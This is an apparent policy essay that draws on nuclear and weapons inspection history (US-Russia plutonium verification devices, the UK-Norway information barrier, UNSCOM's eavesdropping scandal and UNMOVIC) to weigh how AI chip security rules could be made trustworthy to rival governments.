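The engineers found the measurement easier than building a device that both sides could trust. The host had to be certain that the device would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be certain that the host had not rigged its light to show green. Each side therefore wanted to examine the device privately after the other had finished with it. But the host would not want inspectors to take the device home for study once it had measured a secret object.

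One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host secretly rigs five of ten devices. The chance that inspectors use a rigged device and dismantle a sound one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. Rigging more or fewer would not improve the host's chances. If the inspectors dismantle three devices instead of one, the host's best chance of succeeding falls to about 13%. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognize a rigged device when they open it.

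The three parties ended their work in 2002 with prototypes and a draft agreement, but the IAEA never used the system to inspect either country's weapons plutonium. Russian engineers demonstrated another version in 2009.

Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. The NPT bars Britain from helping Norway obtain nuclear weapons, so both governments had to make sure that inspectors learned nothing about warhead design. They swapped roles for a 2009 exercise. Norway played the country with the warhead, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and Britain played the inspecting country without nuclear weapons. British and Norwegian engineers also jointly designed an information barrier, keeping it simple and cheap so that both sides could understand all of it. Even these close allies did not fully work out how to prove that a finished device matched the design.

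Their experience favours small, separate devices over security features inside an AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari, far too many for an inspector to check one by one. Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be unbreakable as long as a break-in leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, but a manufacturer that copied a key would leave no such evidence.

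### American listening equipment in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied. China, India and the Soviet Union voted for the resolution, which gave the inspections much broader formal backing than an American export rule would have. Iraq had just lost the war and was under sanctions, so it had little choice but to accept.

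UNSCOM's inspectors began work within about two months. They oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. In 1995 they gathered enough evidence of unexplained imports to make Iraq admit that it had run a biological weapons programme.

UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it experts and usually went on paying them, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. When Iraq hid documents and equipment, the commission began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how they were being hidden. The UN lacked the skills for this, so the commission needed help from national intelligence agencies.

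American newspapers reported in January 1999 that Washington had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence for itself. In March, The Washington Post reported that American agents working as UNSCOM technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's remote cameras. They had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge, the newspaper said. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM find hidden weapons. UNSCOM had asked for some help with eavesdropping, but that would not explain an operation it knew nothing about.

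For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and other governments now found the accusation harder to dismiss. Russia wanted UNSCOM's Australian chairman, Richard Butler, removed. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. The bombing might have ended its work even without the revelations, but once they were public, few governments would defend sending the same organization back.

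The relay equipment could send accurate images of a missile factory and still help the United States spy on the Iraqi army, and nothing in these reports suggested that the cameras had shown false pictures. A location check could fail in the same way if a chip reported its position correctly but hid other data in its signatures. The Iraqi case therefore gives Chinese officials a reason to ask who builds and services any monitoring equipment.

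In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. China, Russia, France and Malaysia abstained. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue, whereas UNSCOM's had been experts on loan from their governments. Its Swedish chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. In 2003 UNMOVIC used French as well as American reconnaissance aircraft, and it planned to add Russian aircraft and German drones.

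UNMOVIC carried out about 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own searchers later found no stockpiles either. The new staffing rules had made the inspectors more independent, but they could not compel the United States to accept an unwelcome finding.

### What Washington could add later

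Governments paid for negotiated inspections mainly in time.

| Inspections | From first steps to working checks | Who had to accept the checks | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies | 1989 to 2002 | Every member | The United States and Russia left |
| Argentina and Brazil | 1985 to 1992 | Both countries | Still working |
| Test-ban network | 1976 to 2000 | Every signatory | Still working, but the treaty is not in force |
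| Warhead plutonium | Began in 1996 | The United States and Russia | Never used |
| UNSCOM | April to June 1991 | Iraq only | Replaced in 1999 |

UNSCOM started fastest because Iraq could not refuse. An American chip security rule could also start quickly, and Washington could still add some features that made other inspections easier to trust. Washington could give every treaty member a copy of the chip registry, as Open Skies members share images. An international agency could take its own measurements, as the IAEA does in Argentina and Brazil. Inspectors could become employees of that agency, as they did when UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM. The agency would not need the power to switch chips off. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

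Washington would also have to accept checks on its own chips, which Huizenga's text exempts. Russia let American aircraft photograph its bases because Russian aircraft could photograph American ones, and Argentina and Brazil could each inspect the other's nuclear plants.

The chips would be the hardest part to change later. The UN could replace its inspectors within months, but companies would need years to replace millions of chips whose keys a rival did not trust. Governments could leave the old chips under the American rule for now and negotiate over the next generation before any factory made it. The rival's engineers could then help decide how those chips would create their keys, while an international agency gradually took over the registry and the inspectors.
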